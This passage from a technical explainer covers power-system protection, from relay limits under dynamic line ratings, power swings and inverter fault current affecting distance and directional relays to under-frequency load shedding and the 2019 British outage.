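The relay's settings, meanwhile, do not change. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024), a response to a FERC proposal to require dynamic ratings, points out that PRC-023 depends on static seasonal ratings. It warns that a line could at times have more capacity than its relay allows, and suggests that the standard may need to change. The gap could be wider where engineers based the trip settings on a low rating. Idaho National Laboratory's *Variable Transmission Line Ratings* (2024) notes that they often use the summer rating, which is usually the most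 conservative.

The line with the 1,500 A rating and the 2,394 A relay passed the test, but on a cold, windy night a dynamic rating might let it carry 2,100 A in an emergency. That would shrink the margin before the relay trips from 60% to 14%. The dispatch program could then schedule flows that would rise to 2,100 A if a parallel line tripped, and contingency analysis would show no violation. If the loss of the parallel line also pulled voltage down to 85% and raised the load angle to 45 degrees, the relay would trip at 1,955 A, and the grid would lose two lines when the N-1 calculation had allowed for one.

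Many lines will never get into this position. NERC notes that terminal equipment keeps some circuits from approaching their thermal limits, and that stability limits can bind first. The 150% factor also leaves room for modest increases. FERC's Order 881-A, as quoted in TRC Companies' *FERC Order No. 881-A Has Implications for NERC Compliance Programs*, requires companies to re-evaluate protection when an adjusted rating allows more transfer than the existing maximum, and adds that some relay settings might have to change.

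One safeguard is to cap the rating in the EMS at what the relay can support, just under 1,600 A in this example. This loses most of the extra capacity but needs no work in the substation. Engineers could instead reset the relay for the highest rating the software might ever produce. Changing the settings every hour to follow the weather would bring back the risks of switching setting groups. The number of relays to review also makes the work difficult. Ndusorouwa reports that EPRI, a US research institute, has been studying an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings.

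A higher trip current can also leave an overloaded line in service. If the wind dies and the rating drops from 2,100 A to 1,400 A, a line carrying 2,000 A is badly overloaded, but its distance relay will not trip until the line sags into something and causes a fault. PRC-023 is designed to leave overloads to operators because they can choose a better remedy than opening the line. NERC expects dynamic ratings to leave operators with tighter margins and less time to act. It had earlier advised companies to consider ways to cut flows quickly when a rating drops.

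### Power swings

Distance relays can also trip when there is neither a fault nor a sustained overload. After a large disturbance, some generators speed up and others slow down, and power swings back and forth between them until they settle. The power crossing a line is approximately

P = V₁ × V₂ × sin δ ÷ X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the phase angle between them and X is the line's reactance. As two groups of generators drift apart, δ grows, current rises and voltage sags in the middle of the path. If the groups reach 180 degrees apart, voltage at the electrical midpoint falls to zero, and a nearby relay measures the same thing as it would for a three-phase fault there.

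Tripping the line during a stable swing would only weaken the grid, because δ peaks and then comes back. If the swing is unstable, the groups fall out of step and must be separated before the surges damage equipment.

Power swings drove the 2003 cascade from about 16:10:38. Flow between Michigan and Ontario reversed from 3,700 MW westward to 2,100 MW eastward in half a second. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, tripped on zone 1. A long line has a high impedance, so even its zone 1 circle is large, and zone 1 has no time delay to let a swing pass. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the resulting separation partly shielded PJM. But line lengths and relay settings, rather than a plan, determined where the grid split.

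Engineers can use out-of-step tripping to plan for a split in the grid. The relay tracks the apparent impedance. If the impedance enters the protected area on one side and leaves on the other, the generators have slipped out of step. The relay then opens a line chosen in advance, ideally one that leaves generation and load roughly balanced on each side of the split. Elsewhere, swing blocking keeps distance relays from tripping.

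A common form of swing blocking uses a timer and a second circle around the tripping circle. A fault moves the apparent impedance from the load region to its fault value almost instantly, while a swing moves it gradually because heavy rotors take time to change speed. If the impedance stays between the two circles longer than the timer setting, the relay blocks tripping.

The timer setting is therefore based on an assumed swing speed. NERC gives the acceleration of a group of machines as Pa ÷ 2H, where Pa is mechanical power in minus electrical power out, and H is the inertia constant. With half the inertia, the same surplus power produces twice the acceleration, and each stage of the swing takes about 29% less time. Suppose the impedance used to cross the gap between the circles in 60 milliseconds, and the timer is set to 50. At half the inertia, it crosses in 42 milliseconds, before the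 timer finishes, so the relay classifies the swing as a fault. Zone 1 would trip immediately, but Zones 2 and 3 might not, because a faster swing also spends less time inside them.

A shorter timer would detect the faster swing, but a digital relay needs about 17 milliseconds of measurements to register a fault, so the impedance it calculates during a fault also takes time to cross the gap. If the timer is too short, the relay can block itself during a fault. Near inverters, control software also affects the shape of the swing, and Chowdhury advises engineers to re-evaluate both the settings and whether to use swing blocking at all.

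Engineers could widen the gap instead, but that moves the outer circle towards the load. In the worked example, an outer circle 10 ohms beyond the tripping circle all round reaches 83.8 ohms at 30 degrees. At 85% voltage, any load between about 2,020 A and 2,394 A would fall between the circles, including the 2,100 A that the dynamic rating allowed. The relay would classify the steady load as a swing and stay blocked, so it might not trip if a real fault followed.

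PRC-023 used to have a separate requirement to prevent this. NERC (2023) judged it redundant because the main requirement already includes reliable protection for all faults. Newer relays often cancel the block when the impedance stops changing, or when they detect negative-sequence current, which appears when the three phases are unbalanced. A swing affects all three phases equally, so an imbalance indicates a fault. Negative-sequence current cannot reveal a three-phase fault, which is also balanced, so the relay has to rely on a timer or on tracking the impedance.

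## How inverter fault current affects relays

Many digital relays use negative-sequence current not only to cancel a swing block but also to determine a fault's direction and which phases it involves. Their designers assumed this current would come from synchronous generators, the rotating machines in conventional power stations, which supply plenty of it at a predictable angle. Inverters supply much less, and their control software determines the angle.

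### Fault current from generators and inverters

A synchronous generator behaves like a voltage source behind an impedance. When a fault lowers the voltage at its terminals, its current rises to several times the rated value without any action by a controller. Lyu, Xie and McDermott note in *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on Grid Protection* that this behaviour is consistent whatever the generator's size, manufacturer or energy source.

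An inverter's software keeps its fault current much lower. *Fault Contributions From Inverter-Based Resources* (Nagpal, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual limit as 1.0 to 1.3 times rated current. Lyu and colleagues describe an initial transient of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles before the limiter settles. The main relays on high-voltage lines act within about three cycles, so they have to use some of the erratic measurements from this transient.

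Most inverters on transmission grids are grid-following. A control called a phase-locked loop tracks the angle of the grid voltage, and the inverter injects a chosen current in step with it. Nearly all early designs injected balanced current, which has no negative-sequence component. Grid-forming inverters regulate their own voltage, so they respond to a fault more like a generator until they reach their current limit. After that, the limiter shapes the response. Doubly fed wind turbines are a hybrid. The generator's stator connects directly to the grid, while a converter sized for about 30% of the output feeds the rotor.

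Nagpal and colleagues, who include engineers from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, collected about 30 records of real disturbances at wind, solar and battery plants over 25 years. None of the plants was grid-forming. In February 2024, a fault occurred near a group of batteries with a combined rated current of 1,200 A. The batteries should have supplied 1.3 times that rating, or 1,560 A, but they supplied about 860 A. A relay with a pickup of 1,000 A would not have operated.

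An inverter's response to a fault is also hard to predict. *Utility Experience with Inverter-Based Resource Impacts on Transmission Protection* (Saeed, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it varies between manufacturers and between models from the same manufacturer. Detailed waveform simulation models the response most accurately but is impractical for a large grid. Simpler models need control data that manufacturers do not readily share.

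### Finding the direction of a fault

Engineers can split any three phase currents into three balanced sets. The positive-sequence set rotates in the normal order, the negative-sequence set rotates in the opposite order, and the zero-sequence set is identical in all three phases and returns through the earth. The negative-sequence part is

I₂ = (Ia + a² × Ib + a × Ic) ÷ 3

where a is a rotation of 120 degrees. For a balanced load the terms cancel. If 3,000 A flows in phase A and nothing in the other two, I₂ is 1,000 A.

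With synchronous generators, I₂ leads the negative-sequence voltage V₂ by about 90 degrees for a fault ahead of the relay and lags it by about 90 degrees for a fault behind. Many relays combine the two into one number:

z₂ = (|V₂| ÷ |I₂|) × cos(φ + θ)

Here φ is the angle by which I₂ leads V₂, and θ is the impedance angle of the line. A value below the relay's forward threshold indicates a fault ahead of the relay, and one above its reverse threshold indicates a fault behind it.

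In the 2026 conference paper *Evaluating Protection System Performance for a Real-World Weak Grid Area*, Hasan, Velaga and colleagues tested this element on a model of part of Florida's grid that includes a plant with 75 MW of solar panels and 75 MW of batteries. They simulated faults using the inverter manufacturer's model, then replayed the waveforms into physical relays with the utility's settings. On one line they tried three types of fault at three locations under seven grid conditions, including one in which the inverters were the only source at one end.

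For a fault between two phases, the angle φ was measured in each of the first three cycles. The cosines below are calculated with an assumed line angle of 85 degrees.

| Cycle | φ, normal grid | Cosine | φ, inverters only | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99° | −1.00 | 171° | −0.24 |
| 2 | 99° | −1.00 | −138° | +0.61 |
| 3 | 99° | −1.00 | −67° | +0.95 |

With only inverters behind the relay, the directional indication changed from weakly forward to almost fully reverse in three cycles. The negative-sequence element did not detect a forward fault in any inverter-only test.

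A relay can also trip a healthy line by mistake. Nagpal and colleagues report that in January 2024, a fault occurred near a switching station that connected two solar plants to the grid. The relays on the faulted line worked correctly, but those on both solar plants' lines registered the fault in the wrong direction, and all four breakers at the station opened.

A communication link between relays does not always prevent this. In a permissive scheme, a relay trips only if it detects a fault ahead and the relay at the other end signals that it does too. Near a 30 MW solar plant in March 2022, the grid-side relay wrongly indicated a forward fault for half a cycle, 22 milliseconds after the fault began. Its signal took 20 milliseconds to arrive. By then the angle had rotated and the plant-side relay correctly indicated a forward fault, so it tripped, even though the two relays had never indicated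 a forward fault at the same time. Nagpal and colleagues call this one of the most common types of line relay error near inverters.

Zero-sequence current is a better indicator of earth faults. It comes from the earthed transformer between the plant and the grid, so the inverter's software does not affect its angle. The Florida relays used it to detect single-phase earth faults, but only after 1.5 to 4.9 cycles, partly because their logic tried negative-sequence current first. Faults between phases produce no zero-sequence current unless they involve earth. In the inverter-only tests, the distance elements at the plant end missed every fault involving two phases.

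### Identifying the faulted phase

A relay must identify the faulted phase to calculate distance from the right voltage and current. Some relays also open only that phase. A common method compares the angles of I₂ and the zero-sequence current I₀. If the angles match, the fault is on phase A or between phases B and C and earth. If I₂ lags I₀ by 120 degrees, the fault is on phase B or between phases C and A and earth. If I₂ leads by 120 degrees, it is on phase C or between phases A and B and earth.

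Each of these angles typically has a tolerance of 30 degrees or more either way. If an inverter's output is at 55 Hz during a fault while the grid stays at 60 Hz, the angle shifts by 30 degrees every cycle. In March 2021, a fault on phase A near a 145 MW wind plant pulled that phase's voltage almost to zero. The zero-sequence current stayed at 60 Hz, but the inverters' negative-sequence current drifted, and the relay misidentified the faulted phase as C.

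Phase voltages would have given the correct result. Some relays already use voltage when the currents are too small, but Nagpal and colleagues warn that voltage alone may not be enough for faults between phases.

### Errors in distance reach

The impedance calculation still works for a solid short circuit, even with a weak source. An arc or a tree adds resistance, and current from the far end of the line then distorts the reading. If the relay measures current I from its own end and the far end supplies J, the apparent impedance is

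impedance to the fault + fault resistance × (1 + J ÷ I)

If the fault resistance is 2 ohms and the far end supplies 3,000 A, a relay measures 4 ohms of extra impedance when a generator at its own end also supplies 3,000 A. When an inverter plant supplies 300 A instead, the extra impedance is 22 ohms. If the inverter and far-end currents are also 30 degrees apart, the extra impedance includes 10 ohms of reactance, which shifts the apparent fault location by about a quarter of the length of a 40-ohm line.

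Quintero, Lacerda and colleagues, in *Influence of Converter Current Limiting and Prioritization on Protection*, found fault-location errors even with almost no fault resistance. They simulated a test grid in which inverters supplied more than half the power, and applied a fault between two phases and earth at 80% of a line's length. Depending on the inverter controls, the relay's phase-to-earth calculation placed the fault at between 81% and 125% of the line's length. The readings oscillated more with grid-following inverters than with grid-forming ones.

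Inverters can also make a fault appear too close. A nearby fault may leave too little voltage to measure, so mho relays use the voltage angle stored from just before the fault. This is safe when heavy rotors keep the real angle close to the stored one. In March 2022, a fault occurred 99% of the way along a 78-mile line from a doubly fed wind plant. The plant-end relay's zone 1 was set to reach only 85% of the line, but the stored angle no longer matched the actual one and the measured impedance was oscillating. The relay tripped, and the grid lost 400 MW of generation.

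A longer fault gives the angles more time to separate. In October 2023, a 24 MW wind plant on a 50 Hz grid experienced a remote fault that lasted about half a second. The plant's frequency fell below 42.5 Hz, at more than 25 Hz per second. After 436 milliseconds, the stored voltage was 60 degrees out of phase, and zone 1 tripped even though the fault was beyond all three of the relay's zones.

### When the current barely changes or stops

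Relays must also detect failures in their own voltage circuits, such as a blown fuse. The usual sign is a sharp drop in voltage with little change in current, and a fault near inverters can look the same. In May 2024, a three-phase fault near two solar plants lowered the voltage from 102% to 79% of nominal, while current rose only from 2.5% to 7%. The relay registered a failed voltage circuit, which disables distance and directional elements, and this condition lasted 500 milliseconds after the voltage recovered.

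Some inverters stop injecting current during a voltage dip but stay connected, which engineers call momentary cessation. Wang, Pinheiro and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Impact of Inverter-Based Resource (IBR) Modeling*, simulated the grid of the Hawaiian island of Kauai to see how the timing of this cessation affects relays. Relays often got the direction of the fault wrong when the current stopped after one cycle, but got it right when the current continued for four. The current limiter and the fast current controls also made a difference, but whether the power came from solar panels or batteries mattered little.

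A 102 MW wind plant in the records of Nagpal and colleagues behaved this way when a tree touched its line in October 2018. The plant cut its current almost to zero within two cycles, and its distance relay did not operate. The relay at the grid end cleared its side of the fault and sent a trip signal to the plant, but the signal failed because of faulty wiring. The turbines remained connected for about 10 seconds. They tried to restart just as the utility's breaker tried to reclose, and the plant and the grid narrowly avoided connecting out of step.

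### Line differential protection

Line differential protection avoids most of these problems because it uses only current. A relay at each end of the line sends its current reading to the other end. Current flowing into the line counts as positive and current flowing out as negative, so the two readings add up to almost zero when the line is healthy. A fault on the line draws current from both ends, and the readings then add up to the fault current.

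If the grid supplies 4,000 A to a fault and an inverter plant supplies 300 A, the sum is 4,300 A when the currents are in phase and still 3,700 A when the inverter's current is completely reversed. If the inverters are the only source, the sum is 300 A, so the relay needs a sensitive setting. In the Florida tests, the differential elements operated within two cycles even with inverters as the only source. Wang and colleagues also found differential protection reliable on Kauai, except for some high-resistance faults.

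Quintero and colleagues found a possible weakness in their differential element, which uses the ratio of the currents at the two ends of the line. The ratio is about −1 for a healthy line, but just after some faults outside the line, it briefly moved into the tripping region. In one case with grid-following inverters, it stayed there for three samples on a phase that had no fault. The simulations did not show that a complete relay would have tripped, because relays have other checks, but they do show that those checks are important.

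The main drawback of line differential protection is that it needs a fast, dependable communication link along the whole line. The Florida study used fibre-optic cable to connect each pair of relays, as the utility does, on lines 113 and 60 miles long. The relays also have to align their measurements in time. At 60 Hz, an error of 1 millisecond shifts the angle by 21.6 degrees, so a healthy line carrying 1,000 A would appear to have a fault current of about 375 A. Relays often estimate the delay by timing a round trip and halving it, so a path that takes 2 milliseconds longer in one direction than the other would cause this 1-millisecond error.

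If the link fails, the line must rely on distance and directional elements, which inverters disrupt. A differential relay also provides no backup for the next line. Transfer tripping, in which a relay at one end sends a trip command to the other, uses a simpler link, but Nagpal and colleagues say it can still cost too much for small generators.

### How common the failures are

Hasan and colleagues report that inverters caused 5% of recorded relay misoperations, in which protection failed to operate or operated wrongly. They cite NERC's 2025 relay misoperation report for the figure but do not give the number of events or explain how investigators assigned the cause. Incorrect settings, logic and design remained the main causes.

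Researchers say that misoperations caused solely by inverters are still rare because synchronous machines usually contribute to the fault current too. Their tests support this explanation. The relays worked under normal conditions and after the loss of most single elements, and failed only when the loss of a particular line left the inverters as the only source behind the relay. A generation schedule that shuts down the last synchronous machine in an area could have a similar effect without violating any limit in the dispatch program.

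### What IEEE 2800-2022 requires

The IEEE 2800-2022 standard is meant to make the fault response of inverter plants on transmission grids more predictable. During an unbalanced fault, an inverter must inject negative-sequence current that leads the negative-sequence voltage by 90 to 100 degrees, or by 90 to 150 degrees for doubly fed wind turbines. The size of the current must depend on that voltage. The inverter has up to 2.5 cycles for its initial response and up to 4 cycles, or 67 milliseconds at 60 Hz, to settle.

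German rules set the size of the current more explicitly, using a gain typically between 2 and 6. If negative-sequence voltage reaches 20% of nominal, a gain of 2 requires 40% of rated current and a gain of 6 requires 120%, which could be all the current the inverter can supply.

Grid-forming inverters produce negative-sequence current naturally, but it does not always meet the standard. In *How Inverter-based Resources (IBRs) Affect Protection Relay Elements*, Wang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) simulated a fault between two phases halfway along a line, using models from three manufacturers and a generic one, and found that not all of them complied. With a compliant inverter, relays correctly identified an earth fault's phase and direction, as they did with a synchronous generator. The team needed exhaustive tuning to make the current settle within four cycles.

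In *Analysis of Line Distance Elements for Various IBR Controllers and System Conditions* (2025), Pinheiro, França and colleagues simulated 198 earth faults near a 14 MVA inverter plant. The simulations covered every combination of three inverter controllers, three fault locations, 11 fault resistances, and a nearby hydroelectric generator switched on or off. In 67% of the cases, no relay element operated because there was too little negative-sequence current. Two of the three controllers did not regulate this current, so the 67% reflects the choice of controllers and is not a failure rate for real grids.

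The third controller followed the standard, and relays could detect faults with it. But when each trip also required the negative-sequence directional element to operate, the success rate was zero. As a safeguard, that element operates only if I₂ is at least 20% of I₀. The earthed transformer supplied plenty of I₀, while the inverter's limit kept I₂ small. Switching to a zero-sequence directional element solved this problem for earth faults. Another element, which calculates distance from negative-sequence current, detected fewer faults when the hydroelectric generator was off. Pinheiro and colleagues conclude that regulating the current helps but "does not address the entire challenge".

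In *Analytical Evaluation of the Negative-Sequence Impedance Directional Elements in IBR-Rich Transmission Systems*, Meghwar and He found a similar problem in a larger simulated grid. A compliant solar plant produced current at the right angle, but too little to reach the pickup of a relay with traditional settings. Relays with stronger sources behind them were largely unaffected during solid faults. A lower pickup could help, but it must stay above the small negative-sequence currents from unbalanced loads and measurement errors.

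### A proposal to specify the waveform

*From Complexity to Consistency* (Kasztenny, Fischer and Hooshyar, 2026) argues that the standard's time limits are too long. Fast relays and breakers can clear a fault in 25 milliseconds, well before the standard requires an inverter to settle. If a fault spreads from one phase to two, the inverter may start adjusting to the new voltage before it has settled on the old one, so it could comply with the standard throughout and never produce current at the correct angle.

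They propose specifying the current from instant to instant instead. When a fault begins, the inverter would freeze its phase-locked loop and its normal positive-sequence current for at least two cycles. It would then add the change in current that a coil, or reactor, connected at its terminals would cause. The software calculates this from the measured voltages, so no physical coil is necessary. With Z as the impedance of the virtual reactor, the added currents are

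ΔI₁ = −ΔV₁ ÷ Z and I₂ = −V₂ ÷ Z

where ΔV₁ and ΔI₁ are the changes in positive-sequence voltage and current since before the fault. Z is fixed and mostly reactive, so I₂ leads V₂ by about 90 degrees almost immediately.

A large impedance Z keeps the total current within the inverter's limit. In one example, a complete loss of voltage would add about 0.76 times rated current. This added current lags the load current by more than 80 degrees, so the total for an inverter at full output would be only about 1.3 times rated current.

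The method was tested by simulating faults on a 50-kilometre line connected to a 300 MW inverter plant and replaying them into a relay. For a fault between two phases, the ratio of V₂ to I₂ stabilised in about three-quarters of a cycle, and the relay calculated a distance of 49.8 kilometres for a fault 50 kilometres away. It also identified the faulted phases correctly when a fault spread from one phase to two.

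These results are promising, but they come from a generic inverter model, not commercial hardware. Two of the three authors work for a relay manufacturer, and their proposal would put most of the new work on inverter manufacturers. The authors argue that it would save work overall, because engineers now have to model each plant and may have to repeat protection studies after a firmware update. The national laboratory team that tested grid-forming inverters plans to recommend that the standard allow a longer settling time, the opposite change, because four cycles is already hard to achieve.

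Even if manufacturers adopted the proposal, many existing inverters would follow older rules or none. The method also increases fault current only a little, so phase overcurrent relays and distance relays that back up neighbouring lines would still have trouble. Kasztenny and colleagues suggest replacing remote backup with duplicate relays, breaker-failure protection and transfer tripping, which would make protection near inverters more dependent on communications.

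## Under-frequency load shedding

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) disconnects customers when generators and reserves have failed to stop a fall in frequency. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) calls it a last-resort "safety net" for losses too unlikely for N-1 security to cover. UFLS works only if the customers behind the relays are drawing enough power and frequency falls slowly enough for breakers to open in time. Rooftop solar reduces the load available to shed, and declining inertia makes frequency fall faster.

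### How the stages work

A UFLS relay is usually installed in a substation that supplies customers. It calculates frequency from several cycles of the voltage waveform, which takes roughly a tenth of a second. The breaker takes most of another tenth to open, so 0.2 seconds is a reasonable estimate of the total delay. Powercor's *Augmentation Under Frequency Load Shedding*, a spending proposal from an electricity distributor in Victoria, Australia, says schemes generally operate in less than half a second.

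Engineers divide the load into blocks and give each block its own frequency threshold, for example 49.0, 48.8 and 48.6 Hz. After a small loss of generation, frequency dips just below 49.0 Hz and disconnecting one block restores the balance. After a larger loss, frequency keeps falling and the relays disconnect the next block. The relays shed more load the further frequency falls, so nobody has to calculate the shortfall or send a message between substations.

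Under-frequency load shedding works because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. It also works if the grid breaks into islands, because each island then has its own frequency and the relays operate only in islands that are short of power. The North American standard, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, requires planners to identify areas that might separate and to design the scheme for each.

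The highest threshold has to be below the lowest frequency reached after the largest loss of supply that the grid should survive without shedding load. The lowest threshold has to be high enough for load shedding to work before power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which would deepen the shortfall. Powercor warns that a brief voltage distortion can register as a change in frequency and trip a feeder by mistake. Measuring the frequency for longer would prevent more of these errors but would delay every genuine trip.

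### European and North American settings

European law prescribes the load-shedding stages. The table gives the minimum requirements in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU. The last column assumes that a country uses the minimum number of stages and spaces them evenly.

| Area | First stage | Last required stage | Minimum stages | Gap between stages |
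|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 49.0 Hz, 5% of load | 48.0 Hz, 45% in total | 6 | 0.2 Hz |
| Nordic countries | 48.7–48.8 Hz, 5% | 48.0 Hz, 30% | 2 | 0.7–0.8 Hz |
| Great Britain | 48.8 Hz, 5% | 48.0 Hz, 50% | 4 | 0.27 Hz |
| Ireland | 48.85 Hz, 6% | 48.5 Hz, 60% | 6 | 0.07 Hz |

The target rises linearly between the first and last stages. In continental Europe it is 25% of net demand at 48.5 Hz, with a tolerance of 7 percentage points either way. Net demand is what customers use minus what small generators beside them produce. A stage counts only if it disconnects some net demand.

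The North American standard specifies results and leaves the load-shedding stages to planners. In simulations where generation falls short of load by up to 25%, frequency must stay within set curves for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. Planners must include in these simulations large power stations whose own relays would trip them early. The first stage is typically between 59.5 and 59.3 Hz, according to *NERC Recommends Approaches for Underfrequency Load Shedding Programs*, a web page by the consultancy TRC.

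That is 0.8% to 1.2% below nominal frequency, while European schemes start 2.0% to 2.6% below. An earlier start leaves more room for later stages, but less margin before an ordinary loss cuts off customers. NERC's 25% is the shortfall a scheme must handle, whereas the European totals of 30% to 60% are the load it must be able to disconnect. A prescribed list of stages is easier to check, but a simulation can show that a scheme with the right percentages is too slow.

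### How fast frequency falls

The kinetic energy of a rotor depends on the square of its speed. If a grid's machines store energy E at nominal frequency f₀, they store E × (f ÷ f₀)² at frequency f. When the grid loses an amount of generation ΔP, the rotors supply the missing power and their energy falls at that rate. Differentiating at f = f₀ gives the formula for the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) applied earlier to Texas:

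initial RoCoF = ΔP × f₀ ÷ (2 × E)

If a 50 Hz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) of kinetic energy loses 2.5 GW of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 2.5 × 50 ÷ (2 × 100), or 0.625 Hz per second. With 50 GW·s, it starts to fall at 1.25 Hz per second. The table shows both cases up to the first load-shedding stage, which is set at 49.0 Hz with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

| | 100 GW·s | 50 GW·s |
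|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 49.0 Hz | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Further fall during the delay | 0.125 Hz | 0.25 Hz |
| Frequency when the breakers open | 48.875 Hz | 48.75 Hz |

If the next stage is at 48.8 Hz, the low-inertia grid's frequency falls past it before the first stage has disconnected anyone. With gaps of 0.07 Hz, as in Ireland's minimum settings, it would pass three further stages. These figures assume a constant rate of change of frequency (RoCoF). On a real grid, the fall slows as governors and batteries respond and as motors slow down and draw less power.

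AEMO warns that UFLS might not stop a fall in frequency if several generating units tripped when few were running. If frequency fell at 4 Hz per second, for example, it would drop 0.8 Hz between the time the first relay picked up and the time its breaker opened.

Such conditions are most likely around midday in Australia. In its *2025 Transition Plan for System Security* (2025), AEMO expects half of the remaining coal-fired power stations to retire within ten years. It also says owners may begin switching off coal units around midday years earlier, because solar power is plentiful then. Synchronous condensers, spinning machines that produce no net power, can replace some of the lost inertia if fitted with a flywheel. AEMO puts the lead time for many such assets at five years or more.

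### Shedding too much

Low inertia can also cause relays to disconnect more load than the grid has lost in generation. If the grid in the example has 25 GW of load and sheds it in blocks of 10%, each 2.5 GW block exactly offsets the lost generation. With 100 GW·s of inertia, the first block stops the fall at 48.875 Hz and the second stays connected.

With 50 GW·s, the first block stops the fall at 48.75 Hz, which is below the second threshold of 48.8 Hz. The second block's relays therefore finish their measurement and disconnect another 2.5 GW. Generation now exceeds demand by 2.5 GW, and frequency climbs at about 1.25 Hz per second. It would pass 51 Hz in under two seconds if generators did not reduce their output. If some generators tripped on high frequency instead, the shortfall would return with fewer customers left to shed.

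Smaller blocks reduce this risk. With blocks of 5%, the same low-inertia grid disconnects two of them and settles at about 48.65 Hz, just above a third stage at 48.6 Hz. European rules limit each stage to 10% of load on the continent and in Great Britain, 12% in Ireland and 15% in the Nordic countries. The European Commission also tells network companies to avoid adding any deliberate delay to the operating time of relays and breakers. Wider gaps between stages would also help, but there is little room for them above the frequency at which power stations disconnect.

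A more ambitious remedy is to estimate the shortfall from the RoCoF and shed the right amount of load at once. Rearranging the formula gives ΔP = 2 × E × RoCoF ÷ f₀, so the relay needs a value for the grid's kinetic energy. If engineers assume 100 GW·s and the grid has only 50, the relay would calculate a shortfall of 5 GW from a RoCoF of 1.25 Hz per second, twice the real one. The scheme would then shed too much load on days when inertia is low.

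European rules allow load shedding based on the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) only when frequency is above the threshold for the first ordinary stage, outside its normal settling range, and falling faster than it would after the largest loss assumed in the design. These conditions prevent unnecessary shedding after small disturbances, but they do not correct a wrong assumption about inertia.

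Tripping generators can also correct a frequency overshoot. AEMO has schemes that trip generators on high frequency in Tasmania, South Australia and western Victoria, and is adding one in Queensland. To guard against overshoot, NERC's standard sets an upper limit on frequency in its simulations.

Shedding load also raises voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, UFLS raised voltages that were already too high. NERC's standard limits the ratio of voltage to frequency at large power stations, since a high ratio overheats the iron cores of generators and transformers. The ratio must not exceed 118% of its normal value for more than two seconds in total, or 110% for more than 45 seconds. Where a scheme needs it, transmission owners must automatically switch capacitors, reactors or lines to hold voltage down.

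### Britain, 9 August 2019

Just before 5 p.m. on a Friday, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. The line's relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second. But within about a second, the Hornsea offshore wind farm had cut its output by 737 MW because its voltage controls became unstable, and a 244 MW steam turbine had tripped at the Little Barford gas-fired power station.

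Small generators on local networks, known as embedded generation, made the shortfall worse. They have loss-of-mains relays, which disconnect a generator if its part of the network is cut off from the grid. One type responds to a sudden shift in the voltage angle, and the lightning strike shifted it enough to trip about 150 MW of generation. That brought the loss to about 1,130 MW.

Another type of relay responds to the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF), and many had a setting of 0.125 Hz per second. Britain's grid had about 210 GW·s of kinetic energy at the time, which gives a calculated initial RoCoF of 0.135 Hz per second. Another 350 MW or so of embedded generation tripped, although no local network had separated. With half that kinetic energy, a loss of 525 MW would have reached the setting.

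Reserves stopped the fall in frequency at about 49.1 Hz. Roughly a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, removing another 210 MW. Frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, the threshold for the first UFLS stage, and relays disconnected a little over 900 MW of demand. A second gas turbine, producing 187 MW, shut down shortly afterwards, bringing the total loss of generation to almost 1,900 MW. The operator had held about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from a British energy research centre, more than 1 million customers lost power for nearly an hour.

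UFLS worked, since one stage was enough and the rest of the country stayed connected. However, embedded generation accounted for about 500 MW of the roughly 1,700 MW lost before shedding began. Without those trips, the reserves might have been enough to avoid shedding. Britain has since paid owners to change their loss-of-mains settings, raising the RoCoF threshold to 1 Hz per second. The higher threshold would have prevented the 350 MW of RoCoF trips, but it also makes a real separation of a local network harder to detect.

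### Solar panels behind the relay

When a UFLS relay disconnects a feeder, it also disconnects any generation on that feeder. Suppose the customers on one feeder use 10 MW. At night, shedding the feeder reduces the load on the grid by 10 MW. At noon, when rooftop solar supplies 8 MW, shedding it reduces the load by only 2 MW, though the same number of people lose power. If solar output rises to 12 MW, the feeder exports 2 MW, so shedding it increases the shortfall by 2 MW.

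In Victoria, the lowest net load available to the UFLS scheme at any time of year fell from nearly 2 GW in 2018 to 1.2 GW in 2022, according to AEMO figures quoted by Powercor. In projections published in 2023, AEMO expected it to fall to about 870 MW by late 2025 and 576 MW by late 2026.

The national rules aim for enough emergency control to handle events affecting up to 60% of load. In AEMO's modelling, Victoria's sheddable load was below 60% of customers' actual consumption for more than half the time that small-scale solar produced over 1 GW.

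Part of Victoria's problem is the location of its relays, most of which disconnect whole 66-kilovolt loops that supply several substations each. Other states mostly shed smaller parts of the network. Five of the Victorian loops have large wind or solar farms, and loops of this kind export power up to 60% of the time, by as much as 115 MW. Reverse flow from rooftop panels alone was much smaller in AEMO's 2021 review, around 5 to 10 MW on the affected loops and at most 2.5% of the time. But by 2022, reverse flow had appeared on 26 loops that had none in 2018.

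Queensland has relays on individual 11- and 22-kilovolt feeders. In the early afternoon of 25 May 2021, a fault at the Callide coal-fired power station led to the loss of several generators and lines. UFLS stopped the fall in frequency and probably prevented a much wider blackout. The event is good evidence that feeder-level shedding can work in daylight, but little evidence of how it would perform on a day with more solar output and less inertia. The incident report recommended checking whether the scheme would remain effective as both trends continued.

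### Blocking relays on exporting feeders

The simplest remedy is reverse-flow blocking, which stops a relay from tripping a feeder that is exporting power. With dynamic arming, the relay arms and disarms itself as the flow changes. South Australia made dynamic arming mandatory through the Office of the Technical Regulator's *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021). The relays must measure the direction of flow at least once every five minutes and disconnect a circuit only if it is a net load.

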